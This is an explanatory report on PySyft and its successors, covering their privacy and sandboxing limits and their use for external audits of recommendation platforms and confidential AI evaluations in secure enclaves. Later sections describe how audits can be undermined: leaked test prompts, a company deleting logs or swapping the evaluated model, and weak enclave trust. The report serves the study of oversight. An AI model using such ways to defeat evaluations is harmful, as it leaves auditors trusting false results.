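In September 2026, *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues) introduced a competing system for hospitals. It also assessed 14 federated learning frameworks against five requirements for clinical research, of which PySyft fully met one.

| Requirement | PySyft | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Converting data to a common format | Not met | Owners describe their data, but PySyft doesn't harmonise it |
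| Secure and auditable access | Met | Owners control access and approve calculations |
| Reusable, versioned workflows | Partly met | Researchers can reuse code requests, but the design has no versioning |
| Finding suitable data before a study | Partly met | Mock data shows the structure, but researchers must search by hand |
| Traceable results | Partly met | A retrieved result loses its connection to the code request |

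PySyft was one of seven frameworks, out of 14, that got full marks for secure access. FL-Net, the group's own system, got full marks on everything. Süwer and colleagues based the comparison on published descriptions, including a 2021 book chapter about the older PySyft, and didn't test the software.

Some of PySyft's marks are arguably too high and others too low. Süwer and colleagues explain its full mark for secure access only by the owner's control and approval, but the criteria also include encrypted communication, isolated execution and a log of every interaction with patient data. The complaint about versioning looks overstated, because OpenMined's notes from the development of 0.8.2 list "Syft function versioning" and the 0.8.6 README includes a tutorial on code versions.

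The criticism about traceability is more serious. Rachel ends up with two numbers in a notebook, and in a year she might not remember which version of her function produced them. The Datasite still lists her approved request, so she and Owen could probably match the numbers to it, but they would have to do that themselves. A better record of who received which result would also help owners catch differencing attacks.

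### From servers to shared folders

A production Datasite ran on Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, and many data owners have no one who can maintain it. OpenMined's next designs replaced the Datasite server with synchronised files. The first, SyftBox, is a protocol for running computations across a network without centralising the data (OpenMined, *SyftBox*, 2025). Participants install a program on their own computers, and a central server synchronises files between them.

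The second, syft-client, removes the central server too. Researchers and data owners exchange files through cloud storage accounts they already have. OpenMined's main repository now presents this software as PySyft v2. OpenMined's *Syft-client* names both Google Drive and Microsoft 365 in its introduction, but later says that the software works over Google Drive "today" and could extend to others.

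An exchange works like this:

1. The researcher's software creates an inbox and an outbox folder on the researcher's Google Drive and gives the data owner permission to write to them. The owner sees a request to connect and accepts or rejects it.
2. The owner registers a dataset with a mock file and a private file. The researcher can download only the mock file.
3. The researcher writes a Python script, tests it on the mock file and submits it as a job, which travels through the shared folders.
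4. The owner approves the job and runs it on the private file.
5. The script's output files travel back to the researcher.

The two sides don't have to be online at the same time, because the files stay in the folders. OpenMined's *Google Drive Guides* also lists privacy and independence from OpenMined as advantages. Unlike SyftBox, syft-client doesn't make participants' email addresses visible on the network. OpenMined says there is no single point of failure, although everyone currently depends on Google. It also calls the software "production-ready", though the page is marked "Work in Progress". It never called the 0.8 series production-ready, and as late as 0.8.6 it still warned people not to run pilots on private data without its help.

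The basic arrangement is the same as in a Datasite, and so is its main weakness. OpenMined doesn't list differential privacy among syft-client's features, so the two salary requests would work just as well here. OpenMined promises that "only approved results are shared", but in its quick-start example, the owner approves the script, and the next command runs it and marks the output for sharing. The example has no step in which the owner looks at the output, though a careful owner could add one.

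### Does private data stay on the owner's machine?

According to OpenMined's technical notes on the Google Drive connection, an ordinary dataset upload puts the owner's private files in a folder on the owner's Google Drive. syft-client first encrypts the files so that only the owner can read them, and it never shares the folder. This differs from OpenMined's statement that private data "never leaves the data owner's machine".

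An encrypted copy of the data therefore leaves the machine. If the encryption works and the owner keeps the keys safe, neither Google nor the researcher can read it. That would be good enough for many owners, but some hospitals and statistics offices have rules about where they can store records, and an encrypted copy on Google's servers could still break those rules. A more accurate promise would be that private data never leaves the machine in readable form.

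Even that depends on which machine the owner uses. OpenMined promotes syft-client as a good fit for Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's computers. An owner who loads private records into Colab gives Google a readable copy, whatever syft-client does afterwards.

### Are the jobs really sandboxed?

OpenMined also says that jobs run in "sandboxed Python virtual environments". A sandbox normally stops a program from reaching files or networks it shouldn't access. A Python virtual environment only gives a project its own set of software packages, so that one job can use an old version of a library while another uses a new one. A script inside it can still send data over the internet and open any file that the owner's account can open.

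For example, a job meant to calculate an average from `census.csv` could also read the owner's saved passwords and send them to a stranger. Jobs can also require extra packages, and installing a Python package can run code, so the owner has to check the packages as well as the script.

OpenMined's README mentions no container or other barrier around the job. Unless there is one, the owner's review of the code is the main protection against a malicious script, and an owner who misses something could lose more than the dataset. An air-gapped Datasite would at least have stopped the script from sending anything out. Owners can regain some of this protection by running jobs on a separate machine or in a container with no internet access.

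### The return of federated learning

Federated learning, PySyft's original purpose, returned as an add-on called syft-flwr. It combines OpenMined's file exchange with Flower, a widely used open-source framework for adapting ordinary machine learning code to federated training. It can transfer the files through either SyftBox or Google Drive.

In a tutorial, OpenMined gives each of two data owners a portion of the Pima Indian Diabetes data, the same small dataset that PySyft's developers used in 2018. Each owner registers a mock version and a private version. The researcher submits a training job, and each owner reviews it before approving. An aggregator then combines the owners' updates.

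Each owner can read the training code and refuse it, which the 2018 library didn't offer. But an owner who approves the code hasn't checked everything it will send. A training job can produce an update in every round, and each update is a long list of numbers that a human reviewer can't usefully inspect. Encrypting the files in transit keeps outsiders from reading them, but the aggregator could still try to recover patients' records from unprotected updates.

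## Where PySyft has been used to study data and AI systems

The best-documented uses of PySyft are audits of technology companies, which want to protect trade secrets as well as their users' data. The most detailed account describes a study of social media recommendations that ended in 2023. Later trials used PySyft to test AI models.

### The Christchurch Call project

On 15 March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped radicalise him. Jacinda Ardern, then the country's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, responded with the Christchurch Call. Its members promised, among other things, to examine whether their algorithms steer people towards extremist material. Outside researchers couldn't easily check whether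 the algorithms did this, because the evidence was in the platforms' private records.

In September 2022, the governments of New Zealand and the United States joined Twitter and Microsoft in the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which supported OpenMined's work on tools for such research. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked whether the effort could achieve much without the biggest platforms.

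In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) expected researchers to audit Twitter and Microsoft, but OpenMined installed servers at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Dailymotion, a French video platform. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) also mention a collaboration with Twitter, but they and OpenMined describe findings only from LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

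Four outside researchers sent queries to the servers. The first researcher calculated basic statistics so that the others could plan their studies. LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how heavily the algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data, reviewed their proposal and code, then let the code run.

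Accounts of the privacy protection differ slightly. According to *OpenMined*, the page on the UK government's website, each data owner set a privacy budget and PySyft enforced it automatically. OpenDP, which develops the differential privacy library of the same name, writes that LinkedIn required researchers to use that library and that LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets. Both accounts could be true if OpenDP's library added the noise and PySyft tracked how much of the budget had been used. Neither account gives a value for epsilon, the measure of privacy loss, so they don't show how strong the protection was. The UK government page's claim that information about individuals "could not be leaked" is too strong, because differential privacy limits leakage without eliminating it.

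The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The main finding in OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* is that the top 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly. By those figures, the average Dailymotion video in the top 10% got 27 times as many recommendations as the average video in the rest.

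The comparison is hard to interpret because a professional network and a video site recommend different things for different reasons, and LinkedIn's data covered only the first post in each feed. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries. None of the findings in these accounts concerns terrorist content, which was the reason for the project. The pilot showed that outsiders could get useful statistics from private logs, but it did not answer the original question about radicalisation.

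### Connecting researchers to a company's internal tools

OpenMined also designed PySyft to let researchers query an algorithm directly, since logs show only what it has already done. The company running the algorithm installs a domain server (OpenMined's earlier name for a Datasite) in its own cloud account. It then connects the server to tools its engineers already use, such as command-line programs and internal web services, and PySyft makes these available as Python functions.

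For example, suppose a video platform has an internal tool that takes a viewer's history and returns 20 recommendations. A researcher could write a script that generates 1,000 fictional viewing histories, adds one conspiracy video to half of them and compares the recommendations. The script would test the system that real viewers use, without the researcher needing a copy of it.

OpenMined contrasts this with three usual ways of auditing a model, one of which is to use an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests.

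| Kind of access | Problems OpenMined identifies | With a PySyft server |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | The auditor needs computing power and engineers to run it, and the copy may differ from the version in use | The company runs the current version itself |
| A visit on site | The company's rules and resources constrain the work, and only people who can visit can take part | Researchers submit code from anywhere, and staff review it when they have time |
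| An API built by the company | The company decides which kinds of audit the API supports | Researchers write their own code, but the company chooses which tools to connect |

The advantage over a company-built API is smaller than OpenMined suggests, because a platform that doesn't want questions about political posts can leave the relevant tool disconnected or refuse the code request.

The Christchurch Call project also tested only part of the design. The researchers worked with data the platforms had already collected. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined's next project added the ability to supply new inputs to a model.

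### Secure enclaves

Both organisations in that project had information to protect. An AI company doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, and an evaluator may not want the company to see its test questions. Questions about biological weapons could themselves be dangerous, and a company could train its model on any question it saw, which would spoil the test.

OpenMined used a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which software is running inside. Even the owner of the computer can't read the data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one:

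1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. The chip signs the hashes. This signed report is called an attestation.
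4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it sends its data through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result. When it shuts down, it destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

The chip computes on unencrypted numbers, so it is far faster than the encrypted arithmetic in PySyft's early versions. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%. But the parties have to trust the hardware. The chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider could break the protection by working together, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for instance through side channels such as the timing of operations.

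### The UK AI Safety Institute's trial with Anthropic

In 2024, OpenMined tested the use of secure enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's secret tests.

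Each organisation ran its own Datasite, which held its asset and a mock version of it. A third installation of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using AMD's memory encryption and an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The Datasites then sent the real model and questions to the enclave, which ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

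| | Could the institute see it? | Could Anthropic see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Yes | Only a mock version |
| Model weights | Only a mock version | Yes |
| Model architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes |

PySyft handled the mock versions, the code request, the two approvals and a shared log of what everyone did. The chips provided the encryption, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. The model's architecture was visible, which was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would probably want to hide the design of its newest model.

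Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the human steps took about 96% of the time. That figure understates the human work because it leaves out any earlier legal and security discussions. The test used only five rows and a tiny model, so it is little help in estimating the computing time a full evaluation would need.

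Beers and Toner present the trial under the heading "Evaluating Frontier Models", although the model used, GPT-2, was not a frontier model. They make clear that both the model and the questions were public, so the trial tested whether two organisations could approve a computation together, but not whether either would trust the system with confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still judged that such techniques needed significant efficiency improvements before they could work for frontier models.

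### The Gemini evaluations

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on content harmful in Singapore.

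AVERI encrypted the prompts, which came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. It then decrypted the model's responses, and its own staff assessed them. Keeping the prompts secret matters because test questions often leak. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

The evaluators were meant to be able to check Google's code without seeing all of it. OpenMined's tool for this, syft-restrict, lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. Hidden code could add two tensors, for example, but not open a network connection. This restriction is meant to stop hidden code from sending the prompts anywhere.

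In practice, Gemini depended on proprietary functions that Google judged too difficult to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system.

The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that a cloud provider is unlikely to conspire against its customer. That argument is weaker here because the cloud provider, Google, was also the company under evaluation. The arrangement still protected the evaluators well against prompts accidentally ending up in Google's training data, which is probably their most realistic worry. It protected them much less against deliberate cheating by Google, so the "cryptographic guarantees" in *Double Blind Evals* deserve some caution.

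The report doesn't give the model's scores or the number of prompts. It was also written by the participants, and Trask is listed under both Google and OpenMined. But the pilot did protect two organisations' actual confidential assets, which the 2024 trial never did, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Larger models remain a problem. The Gemini test used a single H100, but the biggest models need many processors working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the pattern of communication between processors could leak information about a model.

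### Statistical offices, Reddit and NAIRR

OpenMined's other uses of PySyft are mostly pilots or announced projects. Beers and Toner write that OpenMined was supporting the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy in joint analyses of their data, but they give no results. OpenMined lists the US Census Bureau among its "real-world pilots and partnerships", but does not say there whether it was a pilot or a partnership. In December 2024, OpenMined announced a collaboration with the United Nations to make data from statistics agencies available for study.

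When Beers and Toner were writing, Reddit had recently begun a beta programme with OpenMined, meant to give researchers responsible access to Reddit data in bulk. OpenMined has also been a partner in the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. In September 2025, OpenMined announced a NAIRR project on why students stay in education or leave.

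### Are privacy, security and intellectual property still barriers?

On the UK government page, OpenMined concludes from the Christchurch Call project that the three are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Beers and Toner conclude more cautiously that companies can't use them as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

The stronger claim rests on two platforms and four researchers. The same page repeats OpenMined's warning against running pilots on private data without its help. Given that warning, a company could fairly cite security as a reason to hesitate over using the software. OpenMined had been more cautious in *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, where it said these techniques needed realistic pilots before anyone could safely rely on them.

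It is reasonable to claim, more narrowly, that a company can tell researchers how unevenly its platform distributes recommendations without exposing its users or its algorithm, so privacy in general is not a good enough reason to refuse. The Gemini tests support a similar claim about running secret prompts on a proprietary model.

Companies can still refuse access even when PySyft removes a good reason to do so. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the model owner could reject any question. They suggest laws that would compel access, such as the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States, which would require social media companies to provide data for research vetted by the National Science Foundation. PySyft could make it easier for companies to comply with such a law.

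Researchers also can't easily tell whether the data is complete. Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way of knowing. Bluemke and colleagues call this the edit problem. Suppose 30,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 logged recommendations are for extremist videos, and the company deletes 20,000 of these before loading the log into PySyft. The researcher's code will run without errors but return a share of about 1% instead of 3%.

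An enclave can prove which software ran, and it could record a hash of the model, but that doesn't prove the company gives its customers the same model. An evaluator could send harmless prompts to both models and compare the answers, though this wouldn't catch every difference. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs and swapped models as future design work for OpenMined.

Beers and Toner say the Dailymotion pilot avoided extensive legal review, but Trask, Messing and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in 2026. The difference may be that Google was exposing a valuable model, while Dailymotion was exposing a table of video statistics.

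Anthropic took a very different approach in October 2026, when it began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and METR will publish its results. With this access, the six can follow up unexpected findings in ways that a researcher with a PySyft account cannot, but they also see the secrets that PySyft is designed to hide. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
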